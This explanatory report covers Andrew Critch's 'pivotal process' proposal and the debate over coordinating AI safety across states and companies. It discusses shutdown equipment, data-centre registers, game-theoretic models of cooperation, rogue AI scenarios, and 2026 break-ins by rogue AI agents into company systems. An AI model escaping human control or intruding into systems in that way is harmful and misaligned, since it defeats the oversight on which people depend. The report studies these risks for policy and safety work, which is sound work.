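# Coordinating a shared AI safety project across governments and companies

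## What a distributed safety process is

A distributed safety process is a project in which several states and companies each carry out a separate part of a change meant to make the world safer. The artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Andrew Critch proposed the idea in June 2022, under the name "pivotal process", as a way to protect humanity from advanced AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) responds to people who expected one actor to provide that protection through a single action.

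They were all worried about an AI system that nobody controls. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, uses "loss of control" to describe AI systems operating outside human control and in ways that neither developers nor users intended. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such an event. Some of these events are fairly small, such as when rogue agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into companies' systems in the summer of 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that weeks later the White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing how well American models can hack. Vermeer's paper concerns the most severe kind of event, in which a system spread across the globe threatens human well-being at large.

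### Acts, outcomes and processes

The older term is "pivotal act". A reference page on LessWrong, an online forum for much of the debate about AI risk, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The page says that by late 2021 researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard", meaning that they settle the matter or make a good ending far more likely. It illustrates this with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% isn't, although it is very welcome.

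That definition doesn't limit the number of actors, but the examples people gave did. In his April 2022 post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch described meeting at least a dozen people who seriously held that the first team to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people across the board) should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. The methods he listed include hacking into competitors and destroying their data, wrecking hardware with tiny robots, and making threats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, used "burn all GPUs" (the chips on which most AI runs) as shorthand for an act of the required size.

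Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance when an AGI has leaked onto the internet. He rejected a plan in which AGI developers would build such devices themselves, solely because of who would control them, even if the devices were identical to ones he would support.

The June post turned this into a distinction between three terms. A *pivotal act* is a single world-changing act, taken by one agent-like entity (a person, an institution, or an AI system), that moves humanity off a dangerous path. A *pivotal outcome* is the safer state of the world, however many actors bring it about. A *pivotal process*, which this report calls a distributed safety process, is a way of reaching that outcome without any one institution making the whole change.

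Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and connected household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters, which disable electronics with a burst of energy, physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch said the example needed a lot more detail, but he asked readers to assume it would be enough to make the world safe, because his subject was how it might come about. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if several states and companies did different pieces, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. He thought the process would be safer, mainly because a laboratory planning to do it all alone would frighten its rivals, but he granted that it "involves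 solving a ton of coordination problems" and did not predict that humanity would solve them.

Something like the immune system would also have to involve many participants, because a short-range device has to sit close to whatever it is supposed to disable. Someone in each country and each building has to let it in. Vermeer looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach. He set aside high-powered microwave attacks, which are similar to Critch's emitters, because they would be hard to scale to the whole world. Nuclear explosions in space produce a pulse that reaches much further, but he roughly estimates that it would take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the Earth's land at high strength, and ordinary walls would weaken the effect on the machines inside.

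The card-deck test is awkward to apply to such a project because each piece on its own may be a 50-to-51 card. A commenter under Critch's post complained that the usual definition of a pivotal act rules out asking which small shifts would together move the equilibrium. That is the natural question to ask about a distributed process, so the test has to apply to the finished whole. A patched operating system or a register of data centres would fail the test alone, but that is not a reason to leave either out.

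### Hard cases

Critch gives an example of a distributed safety process but does not say exactly what counts as one. The boundaries matter because a loose definition would include much of international politics.

An actor belongs to a distributed process in its own right only if it can withhold its part and the others would then have to persuade it to take part. A government that hires forty contractors to build and install the emitters is still a single actor, because it makes the decisions and can replace any contractor that leaves. But a contractor that can't be replaced may be a full participant. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that etch the finest features onto chips. If a foreign government's plan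 depended on new machines of this kind and ASML refused to supply them, the government could not turn to another supplier.

A distributed process needs a shared plan. The plan need not be a signed document, as long as each actor knows roughly what the whole is meant to be and which part is its own. Without a plan, software firms everywhere might still fix their own products over several years, each for its own commercial reasons, and make the internet so secure that a rogue AI's attacks fail. That would be half of the immune system, and perhaps a pivotal outcome. Critch's wording might even count it as a process, since he asks only that the actors "separately" institute different parts of the change. But the term would then no longer be useful, because no firm's decision would depend on any other's, so no firm could let the others down and there would be no joint project to abandon halfway.

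A treaty under which everyone only abstains comes closer to meeting the definition. Suppose ten states promise not to train any model above a certain size. They decide independently and have a common plan, and if they all keep their word, the result could be as good as anything the immune system offers. But the treaty falls outside the definition because every state makes the same contribution, and none builds a component that fits with another's. It still shares the problems of getting rivals to promise and catching them if they cheat. In practice, a treaty of pure abstention may hardly exist. To know whether the others are abstaining, the states need inspectors, records of chip sales and a way to handle disputes, and once different states and firms supply those things, the treaty has distinct parts that work together.

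The most debatable case is a coalition that imposes the result on outsiders. Export controls on AI chips already work this way, though their purpose is strategic rivalry more than safety. As Epoch AI describes, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and several allies control exports of chip-making machines and key components. Each government runs part of the controls, and China hasn't agreed to any of them. China also resists them. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

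A safety coalition built the same way counts as a distributed process, because "distributed" describes who carries out the parts, not who has consented. The label therefore offers little reassurance. From outside, twelve governments forcing a thirteenth to accept emitters look much like one government doing it. Yudkowsky pressed this point in the discussion under Critch's post, asking what violence Critch envisioned against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. Any proposal of this kind should name the actors who carry it out and, separately, those it is imposed on.

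### The actors and what they control

Nearly every proposal involves four kinds of actor, and each controls something the others lack. Chip makers control the hardware and who receives it. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Cloud companies control the buildings, the power supply to the machines and the list of customers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. AI developers control how their models are trained, what safeguards they have and who may use them, but often don't control the machines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and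 rent the rest. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million. A cloud company could therefore, in principle, cut off a developer's access to computing. Google is a chip designer, a cloud company and a developer, which makes it harder to divide duties among the three.

Governments control law, territory and exports. Several already have rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Many also have a specialist body, usually called an AI safety institute, that studies and tests advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of a government department, researches what models can do and how to reduce the risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

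These institutes control little besides expertise. The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, but it has no legal power to make a company hand one over. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days, but one state had been able to interrupt another's part of the work by pressuring its own companies. The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for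 AI safety* (2026) describes the center as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.

### A running example

A small invented case makes the coordination problems easier to see. It has five actors. State X and State Y are rivals, and neither can give the other orders. A chip maker, a cloud company and an AI developer all have their headquarters in X. The cloud company runs large data centres in both states, the developer rents machines from it, and each state has some data centres of its own. The five are considering a project with four parts:

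- **(A) Repairing critical software.** The AI developer uses its models to find flaws in the software that power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on. The two states and the cloud company install the repairs in the systems they run.
- **(B) Registering large data centres.** Each state keeps a list of every data centre on its territory that is big enough to run a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the most capable level at the time. The cloud company reports its sites, and the chip maker reports its large deliveries so that somebody can compare the two.
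- **(C) Installing shutdown equipment.** The chip maker builds devices that can disable the machines in a data centre. The cloud company fits them in its buildings, and the states do so in theirs.
- **(D) Agreeing who may order a shutdown.** The two states negotiate the rule, and the three companies undertake to follow it.

This is a milder version of the immune system. The equipment sits inside known buildings and need not destroy anything, since a reliable way to cut the power might be enough. Vermeer left such local measures out of his study but thought them likely to be critical to any overall strategy. However, they could not reach a rogue AI running on unregistered machines or scattered over thousands of ordinary ones.

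The example meets the criteria above. X could pass laws that make its three companies more like contractors, but its laws don't bind Y's government. The participants share a plan, and each has something to do besides abstain.

Even if all five agree in principle, several questions remain. Is it worth X's while to involve Y, or should X do what it can alone? How much safer would anyone be if the software repairs succeeded but a third of the data centres were never registered? Who would pay for the equipment, and why would the cloud company install it first when its competitors might never follow? How could X find out whether a device in a building in Y works or only appears to, and how sure does X have to be before it goes ahead? What happens if every large data centre has a working off switch but the talks over who may use it have collapsed?

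Even with all four parts finished, someone still has to decide whether a particular AI has gone rogue. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need. A commenter on Critch's post, who has a background in hardware and software systems, raised the same difficulty. The commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any recognisable behaviour, and asked what a shutdown system in the United States should do about a rogue AI that seems to be in China or Russia.

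## The case for many actors instead of one, and the objections

Every actor that joins a safety project can also delay it or walk out, so the case for having several needs some explaining. Critch first made it in reply to an argument that he had heard from dozens of people. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* sets that argument out in three steps:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with human values extremely carefully.
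2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to build the means of destroying everyone else's hardware.

Critch agreed that AGI is dangerous and that somebody has to deal with the other projects, but he wanted the second step of the argument to read "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". The change matters because a group with a safe AGI could look for help, and the conclusion follows only if no help is coming.

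He also agreed with one of Yudkowsky's gloomier claims. Yudkowsky had argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning things an AI could do that are feeble enough to be safe and still powerful enough to stop every other AGI from destroying the world. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch treats this as a reason to keep so much power out of any one actor's hands. The two men therefore agree that protecting the world takes a great deal of power, and disagree about how to assemble it. Critch's two posts together argue that:

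- a developer that plans a unilateral act will frighten its rivals into racing;
- it will have to recruit people who are willing to violate other people's boundaries;
- it doesn't need force, because demonstrations of what AI can do may persuade outsiders to help;
- a change made piece by piece is safer than one made all at once;
- a distributed process is therefore both safer and easier than a pivotal act, though it may still fail.

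### Fear among rivals

Suppose a laboratory plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. Some of its staff leave for other companies, and the plan leaks. Its rivals now expect an attack on their property, and they may also fear being hurt if a raid on their hardware goes wrong. They also learn that whoever comes second will permanently lose the chance to compete. Critch expected people in that position to grow desperate, take more risks and neglect safety. This can happen even if the laboratory never carries out its plan.

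*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the case for racing. Two of them are that sufficiently powerful AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead so large that nobody else can resist, and that some competitor is already racing or soon will be. A laboratory that intends to disable everyone else's machines gives its rivals reason to believe both, which helps explain why such a plan would be so provocative. If the AI developer in the running example adopted this plan, State Y would have an argument for building its own AGI first.

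One commenter under the June post thought that a laboratory's intentions would make little difference. Once it had a well-aligned AGI, it would ask the AGI what to do, and the AGI would persuade it to act unilaterally or not to, whichever was best. Rivals could foresee this, so the laboratory's earlier opinions shouldn't affect how hard they race. A rival government is unlikely to find this reassuring, because it would have to trust that the alignment had worked and that an AGI aligned with somebody else's values would give advice it could accept.

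However, the commenter's reasoning exposes a gap in Critch's premise. If declared plans don't matter, rivals have reason to fear any laboratory that gets close to AGI, even one that has renounced pivotal acts. Recent writing on government projects supports this. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that countries left out of the first AGI project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project set up a geopolitics division with plans for threats of military action. Neither work assumes that the project intends to destroy anyone's hardware. Its ability to dominate others would be frightening enough. So a promise not to attempt a pivotal act won't calm a race by itself. The actors would also have to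 become less able to carry one out, and a distributed process could help if no participant held all the parts.

### The people a unilateral project needs

Critch's second worry is that a project that means to act against the rest of the world has to hire people who will tolerate that stance. He predicts in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that they will be bad at working with other institutions, which will then keep their distance. As the team grows, its members will know each other less well, and a new recruit with ordinary opinions may look like a potential traitor. If the team obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can step in. The June post adds that people who would violate others' property for the greater good might also violate their employer's, and leave with its AGI on a thumb drive.

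Critch offers no cases to support these predictions. He does say that the successful laboratories of the time, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't seem to share the pivotal-act philosophy. That is consistent with the philosophy being self-defeating, but a laboratory that held it would have had good reason to keep quiet. The premise also fits companies better than governments, because armies and intelligence services already employ many people who will break into foreign systems under orders, and have long experience managing them.

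The main reply to this part of Critch's case came from a commenter calling himself "Rob B", almost certainly Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger called it "awesome" that Critch had raised distributed processes, but objected to treating everyone who favours a pivotal act as a villain. He argued that if there is a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act, and decent people have learned never to discuss the subject, then in that 10% of cases someone will have to improvise one in a hurry, without the years of open criticism that might have exposed a bad plan. He also thought that some acts would be much less destructive than burning all GPUs, such as using AGI to create fast-running emulations of the best human thinkers, who could then monitor AI projects around the world and intervene more precisely.

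That is a good argument for open discussion, but it does not refute most of Critch's premise. Researchers can study emergency measures in public without any laboratory adopting one as its business plan, and Critch himself wanted humanity to have a way to shut down hardware in an emergency.

### Persuading outsiders

A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. Critch suggested that it show these to influential people who are neutral about AI and had thought such capabilities impossible. Some of those people could then help bring in regulation, and the company would not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

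One commenter on the April post answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world in which they are worried about AGI and most organisations are not. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't get the United Nations to care. They have considered outside help but don't expect to get it. The commenter called this the biggest crux of the dispute, and it probably is, because people who expect institutions to listen rarely see much appeal in acting alone.

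Sceptics compared AI with gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The danger of a plague is easy to understand, and no giant industry depends on the research, yet years of warnings and a pandemic had not produced a worldwide ban by 2022. AI is harder to understand and far more profitable, so the comparison is a strong reason not to expect much from evidence alone. It is a weaker guide to how governments will act, because a sufficiently capable AI could threaten their own hold on power, which they tend to take more seriously than a general risk to the public.

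Another commenter under the April post suggested that the less technical ability a plan has, the more political ability it needs, and vice versa. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill and someone with unlimited political power would need no technology, but any realistic plan needs some of each. Critch welcomed the idea and said he had considered writing about a similar trade-off.

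The same commenter noted that weaker and less general AIs are easier to align and test. If State Y agrees to fit shutdown equipment in its own data centres, nobody needs an AI strong enough to disable them against Y's will. Political agreement can therefore reduce how much dangerous technology the project needs. Yudkowsky's claim that weak acts can't be pivotal may well hold for an actor working against everyone else, but not for one that the others have given access.

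Persuasion may also depend on timing. The commenter thought that a shock such as Covid-19 can change politicians' priorities without making them wiser. Someone who already knew the people at the American drug regulator and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready when the pandemic began could have won approval much faster. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) similarly drafts a treaty that few governments would sign today, in case some event suddenly changes their minds.

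### Changing the world in pieces

Critch thought a distributed process would be safer partly because it doesn't change the whole world at once. If one country installs a faulty shutdown device in its data centres, other countries can learn from the problem before they install their own. He also thought a distributed process would cause less alarm.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan seemed mild only because Critch had left it vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether it involved superhuman AGIs rewriting the world's software. He asked who would run the global dictatorship that operated the pulse emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and whether its drones would kill political leaders who objected. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*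 argued more gently that it is clear why the world is safe if nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, but that nobody had described an equally clear result that a distributed process could plausibly reach.

Yudkowsky was right about the immune system, because a network that must reach every computer has to reach the computers of people who refuse. The running example covers only large, known data centres, which makes it both less frightening and less protective.

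Later proposals are more specific. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a treaty in which the NATO countries and China limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI. After a fixed period, a new organisation would specify the conditions for raising the limit. He expects the signatories to pressure other states to join. The draft treaty from Forethought would cut countries off from AI-related trade if they refused to stop training frontier models. Both proposals include the coercion that Yudkowsky predicted, though it is closer to sanctions than to killer drones.

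Bensinger objected to the number of actors because each additional step or participant gives a plan another way to fail. He worried about "Rube-Goldberg-machine-like" proposals, so elaborate that nobody can find the step that is supposed to save the world, let alone check whether it would work. He also expected design by committee and long delays.

He then distinguished two meanings of "safer". A measure can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm.

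A distributed process can be less likely than a unilateral act to cause a catastrophe, yet leave the total chance of one higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unilateral act has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise always works. A distributed process has only a 1% chance of causing one, but it has a 60% chance of finishing in time, and if it doesn't, someone else's AGI causes a catastrophe half the time. The total chance of a catastrophe is then about 21% with the process and 10% with the act. To do better than the act, the process would need more than about an 82% chance of finishing in time. If the act had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, a 42% chance of finishing in time would be enough.

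It is very generous to assume that the act otherwise always works. A team that burned every GPU would make enemies of every government on Earth, and the factories could make more GPUs. Still, the example shows that for Critch's argument to hold, a distributed process must be gentle and also have a decent chance of finishing before somebody builds a dangerous AGI.

Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of some group learning how to build one, and he expected careful groups to be slower than careless ones. Any unnecessary step for a careful group at that stage seemed to him "like suicide", though he was happy to slow the whole field down beforehand. His objection therefore applies to a distributed process that ties up the most careful developer in negotiations at the end, but much less to one that delays everybody early on.

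The commenter who had asked about small shifts answered that thinking in terms of pivotal acts rules out useful measures in advance, such as a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. No single such measure would save the world, but many together might. The commenter suspected that people who dismiss this possibility already believe that sudden jumps determine the course of history. If they also think disaster is very likely, they will be drawn to dramatic gambles because they see little to lose.

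Bensinger said that this misread him. He saw a pivotal act as a targeted solution to a specific problem, not as a gamble. He didn't think that everything happens in jumps, but he expected AGI to, because it is an invention and inventions go abruptly from not working to working. He also expected general ability, once it appeared, to extend across many fields, much as a machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit ones. An AI that was excellent at physics would soon be at least passable at chemistry. The two still largely disagreed at the end of the exchange. The commenter gave deliberately planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution, and Bensinger gave roughly the same odds that a distributed process would be what saves the future, if anything does.

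### One AI project or several

Much of the later debate is about who should build AGI, which is a slightly different question from who should protect the world from it. A country could have a single AI project and still take part in a distributed safety process. The two questions are connected because merging the developers would create an actor far better equipped to carry out a pivotal act.

In 2024 a US government commission called for a programme to build AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends precautions for a project of that kind. They include a team, separate from the people managing the risks, that would estimate the probability of catastrophe at every stage. The project would also develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement on limiting AI, so even a plan for one country's project makes some provision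 for cooperating with others.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if all Western AGI development were merged. Western companies would stop racing each other, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also reduce the racing without a merger. Competition can benefit safety too, since companies have an incentive to find and expose flaws in each other's systems. The merged project might gain a longer lead over China, which would give it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. Merging could strengthen or weaken security, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would be a much more tempting target.

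The biggest concern in that analysis is concentration of power. If several companies have comparable AI, some outsiders have the expertise to notice misconduct and a motive to report it. A merged project could have formal checks and balances, but these would only be policies, which the project might ignore once it was powerful enough. The analysis concludes that merging is probably harmful on balance, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

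Forethought's 2026 proposal is meant to keep the advantages of a single project while dividing control of it. It is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI for them. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. Forethought tentatively prefers this arrangement to an American project, regulated private companies or a project led by the United Nations.

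The proposal addresses some of Critch's concerns, since no government could make the largest decisions alone. But to China's government, it would look like nine governments planning a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which is close to the threat that he thought would make rivals race. The comparison lists racing or conflict with China as a disadvantage relative to a United Nations project. Another listed disadvantage, which echoes Bensinger's worry about committees, is that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent handling of the AI.

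The case for sharing control depends on how quickly AI would improve after AGI. Forethought argues that if AI rapidly became superintelligent, the first project might turn into a world government even if nobody had planned it, so it would be better for several democracies to run the project than for one to. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. This makes the original pivotal-act scenario less plausible, since it requires a laboratory to keep control of its AGI long enough to shut down everyone else.

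### What the facts could settle

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much force is acceptable against a country that refuses to take part. Much of the rest depends on how suddenly AI will advance and whether governments will listen, and there is now some evidence on both questions that nobody had in 2022.

AI has improved very quickly, but no one has pulled far ahead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. So far, that fits the gradual picture better than one in which a single inventor suddenly leaves everyone behind. It also supports Bensinger's concern about delay, because a developer with a seven-month lead can't wait through two years of negotiations. A sudden jump could still come later. Forethought considers it fairly likely that AI will at some point begin to improve itself explosively, and says that nobody yet knows how fast or how concentrated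 this would be.

Governments have proved more willing to act than the most pessimistic commenters expected, though often for reasons other than safety. The American chip controls began only four months after Critch's second post, and governments have since set up AI safety institutes. The rogue agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026 were the closest thing to a test of Critch's idea about demonstrations. The White House acted within weeks, but only with a voluntary scheme. The dispute over the British testers' access suggests that even governments that accept the need for testing may hinder each other.

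Governments have accepted much more outside control when their leaders were frightened enough. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. In the years that followed, states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to let international inspectors into their nuclear facilities, which gave outsiders more control than any earlier voluntary agreement had.

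## How separate parts combine into a result

Bensinger's objection that every extra participant gives a plan another way to fail applies only to some joint projects. Ten laboratories looking for the same vaccine are more likely to find it than one, but if ten villages each maintain a stretch of the same dyke, all of them will flood if one neglects its stretch. How hard it is to coordinate a safety project depends largely on which of these it resembles, and one project can contain parts of both kinds.

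### Sums, weakest links, best shots and thresholds

Economists call this sort of protection a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. They traditionally assumed that the amount available was the sum of what people contributed. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described two alternatives, the weakest link and the best shot. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) defines the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount everyone receives. The table below adds a threshold rule, under which total effort brings no benefit until it reaches a level T and then brings a fixed benefit V. It applies each rule to five actors, four of whom contribute 10 units while the last contributes 2.

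| Structure | Formula | Result for 10, 10, 10, 10 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 42 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 10 |
| Threshold | X = V if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | V if T is 40, nothing if T is 45 |

If the lowest contributor raised its contribution from 2 to 10, the sum would grow by about a fifth, the weakest-link result would be five times as large, and the best-shot result wouldn't change.

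The structure also affects who is tempted to leave the work to others. Under the best-shot rule, everyone except the leader can stop without lowering the result, but under the weakest-link rule, anyone who does less than the rest lowers it for everybody, including themselves. Theory predicts the least free riding with weakest links and the most with best shots, and Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. Their players moved in sequence, though, so later players could respond to earlier choices. Weakest-link groups whose members must choose simultaneously can do very badly.

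The parts of the running example combine in different ways. Part A, repairing critical software, starts with a search for flaws that is close to a best shot, because once the strongest model has found a flaw and someone has written the repair, everyone can copy it. Competitors may also give up little by sharing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda drawn up by scientists from several countries, notes that some safety advances offer hardly any competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Installing the repairs is more like a sum, because each bank or power grid that installs them makes the world a little safer. Within a single network, though, the outcome may depend on the least protected machine, because an intruder needs only one way in.

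Part B, the register of data centres, is more like a threshold. If the states' lists account for 30% of the chips the chip maker has delivered, the rest could be anywhere, and nobody can tell cheating from slow paperwork. When the lists account for nearly everything, a missing delivery stands out. Part C, the shutdown equipment, is a weakest link if a rogue AI can copy itself from a building that has the equipment to one that doesn't. Part D, the rule on who may order a shutdown, is a weakest link in which each state can only sign or refuse, and one refusal leaves no agreement.

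Parts B, C and D also depend on each other. The cloud company can fit a device in its own building without a register, but the project needs the register to know whether it has covered every large site. The devices are of little use if nobody has the authority to switch them on. Part A would be worth having even if the other three failed.

### The arithmetic of a chain

When every part must work, the probabilities multiply. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named his model after the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them malfunction. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. A q of 0.95 can describe someone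 who always takes 5% off the value, or someone who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product. For a chain of necessary safety measures the ruinous kind of mistake is the relevant one, and the formula becomes

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability that part i succeeds and P is the probability that the whole project does.

If a project needs ten parts to succeed and each is 95% likely to, the project's chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty such parts, it is 36%. For a 90% chance with ten parts, each would have to be about 99% reliable. Strong parts also can't make up for a weak one. If the talks over part D have a 50% chance of success, everything that depends on them has at most a 50% chance too.

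Suppose two participants independently attempt each part, each has a 5% chance of failing, and one success is enough. The probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Ten parts then all succeed with a probability of 0.9975¹⁰, or about 98%. Extra participants can therefore make a plan much more reliable, provided they duplicate existing parts instead of adding new ones.

Kremer's own model doesn't allow for this kind of backup, because he assumes that two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. A backup helps only if it could do the whole job alone. Two developers can search the same software for flaws, and two manufacturers can make shutdown devices, but only State Y can register the data centres on its territory.

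The 98% also depends on the two performers failing for unrelated reasons. Two developers may overlook the same flaw because they trained their models on similar code, and two device makers may both fail to deliver because they buy components from the same factory. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) raises the related concern that AI agents built partly from the same components could share vulnerabilities. If half of each performer's 5% chance of failure comes from a cause that would also defeat its backup, the chance of completing all ten parts drops from 98% to about 77%.

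Shared causes have the opposite effect when they connect different parts, raising the project's chance of success. If all ten parts depend only on whether X and Y keep talking to each other, they will succeed or fail together, and the project's chance of success is 95%, not 60%. Simply multiplying the parts' chances therefore gives too low an estimate for a project whose parts face the same main risk. Planners should look for shared causes mainly between a performer and its backup.

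Multiplying probabilities also shows why it is risky for many developers to act separately. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, discusses the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that someone does harm by mistake grows with the number of uncoordinated, well-meaning actors. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 40%.

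Kremer's formula also implies that good work in a chain is worth more when the rest of the work is good. Raising one part's chance of success from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points to the overall chance if the other parts are certain to succeed, but less than one point if together they have a 10% chance. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled workers end up in the same firms. In a safety project, an actor likewise has more reason to do its part well when it expects the others to do theirs well.

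### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which actors may fail to cooperate even though all of them would gain from it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each actor does better by shirking whatever the other does, so both shirk. In an assurance game, each actor prefers to do its part if the other does and to shirk if the other doesn't, so mutual cooperation and mutual shirking are both stable. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) traces the assurance game to a story Rousseau published in 1755, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, while each can catch rabbits alone.

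The same project can be an assurance game for states and a prisoner's dilemma for companies. For part C, suppose states X and Y each decide whether to have shutdown equipment fitted, and two rival cloud companies face the same decision about their own buildings. To use invented numbers, the equipment costs each side 2 units and makes nobody safer unless both sides fit it. A state values the added safety at 10, but a company values it at only 5 because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company that skips the equipment while its rival fits it can also charge less and take customers worth 4 from the rival.

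| What happens | State's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both fit the equipment | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| It skips, the other fits | 0 | 4 |
| Neither fits | 0 | 0 |
| It fits, the other skips | −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 |

A state that expects the other to install the equipment gets 8 by installing it too and nothing by skipping it, so it installs it. A company skips the equipment whatever it expects its rival to do. Even if it expects the rival to install it, the company gets 4 by skipping and only 3 by installing. The companies would be in an assurance game if each valued the added safety at more than 6, or if customers had no reason to move to the company without the equipment.

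Real companies probably undervalue safety in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little incentive to prevent them. The paper on insurance adds that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, yet each developer is tempted to cut corners and let its competitors bear most of the cost. The overall result therefore depends on the worst performer, which is a problem when every developer has this incentive.

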